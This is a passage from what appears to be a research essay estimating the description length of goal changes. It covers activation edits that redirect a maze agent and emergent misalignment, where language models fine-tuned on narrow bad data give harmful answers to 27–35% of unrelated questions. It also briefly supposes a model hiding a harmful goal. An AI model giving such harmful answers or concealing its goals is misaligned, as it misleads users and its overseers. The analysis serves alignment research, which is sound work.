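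The edit adds one number to every activation in a layer. The results depend on the layer and the number:

| Edit | Target | How often the agent took it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Blue key | 93% |
| Add 4.8 in a late layer | Green key | 94% |
| Subtract 5.8 in the same layer | Red key | 52% |
| Add 0.3 in an earlier layer | Red key | 75% |
| Best edit in the first layer | Gem | 50% |

If we choose among five layers and about 200 possible numbers, specifying the edit takes 11 bits, close to the length of the goals in the running example. The agent seems to lose no competence for the green key. It is less reliable for the red key and the gem, and with the most extreme numbers it more often collects nothing.

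Unequal reliability matters because the competence test multiplies each program's weight by its chance of passing. Suppose a program has to reach its target in ten mazes in a row. At 94% per maze, the green-key version passes 54% of the time. At 52%, the red-key version passes about 0.14% of the time. The test alone therefore raises green's weight relative to red's by a factor of about 370, equivalent to a length difference of eight or nine bits, even though the two edits are the same length. A shorter route to a reliable red-key agent may exist, but this edit doesn't provide one.

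Here too, the goal may be unchanged. Activations in this network are strongly negative at the start of a game and rise as the agent collects things. Adding a positive number makes them look as they would later in the game, when the blue key is already gone. The agent may still be pursuing the full sequence, but with a false record of its progress. This interpretation doesn't explain why subtracting a number leads the agent to the red key, which the author also finds puzzling.

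In another test, the author set activations to zero in three arms of a maze, and the agent always went to the remaining one. When the keys changed places, the agent still avoided the same three arms, so this edit controls where the agent goes more than which object it seeks. The post also warns that most results come from one stage of one network's training, and that the added numbers may push the network into states that never occur in normal play. All the targets were part of the original game, so the experiment doesn't show how long an edit would have to be for a target the agent had never learned to seek.

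### Language models that turn harmful

The broadest changes come from emergent misalignment. When developers fine-tune a language model (train it a little further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, it may start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tests three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material respectively. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its subject, eight times each, and 27%, 35% and 27% of the answers were misaligned.

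Such studies often change only a small share of a model's parameters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses adapters, which leave the original parameters fixed and add the product of two thin matrices, each 32 numbers wide, to each large matrix. For a large matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter has about 262,000 parameters, or 1.6% as many as the matrix. At 16 bits per parameter, the adapter for that one matrix holds about 4 million bits, many times more than one would expect a goal to need.

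The adapter can be described more briefly because it is the result of a computation. If the training procedure is the same for every goal, we need only the training examples and the random choices made during training to specify the adapter. If the model can write suitable examples from a 400-bit instruction, describing the edit takes little more than those 400 bits plus the fixed procedure. The number of changed parameters can therefore greatly overstate the extra bits needed, and two updates of the same size may have very different description lengths.

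The effect on capability is less clear. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* counts an answer as misaligned only if another model rates it reasonably coherent, which excludes gibberish but doesn't test whether the model can still solve hard problems. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), one of four models did worse on standard tests after harmful fine-tuning, partly because it stopped giving answers in the required format. The other three did not show this problem. Such fine-tuning can therefore reduce capability, but often seems to leave most of it intact.

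It may not be a change of goal, however. A capable model with a harmful goal would have little reason to give acceptable answers two thirds of the time, unless it was hiding that goal. A new tone or persona, or a set of bad habits that some questions trigger, would produce the same mixture of good and bad answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the alignment that earlier training added. On that account, the harmful behaviour was already in the model, like the second goal in the program with a switch, and the size of the update reflects how easily the earlier training is undone.

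To learn about extra bits from fine-tuning, researchers could train copies of one model towards several unrelated goals. They could then give each copy unfamiliar problems that it can solve only by planning for its new goal. If all the copies did equally well, the lengths of the shortest training recipes would give comparable upper bounds on the extra bits. Rates of harmful answers can't replace this test, because a model can give bad advice without being good at pursuing any goal.
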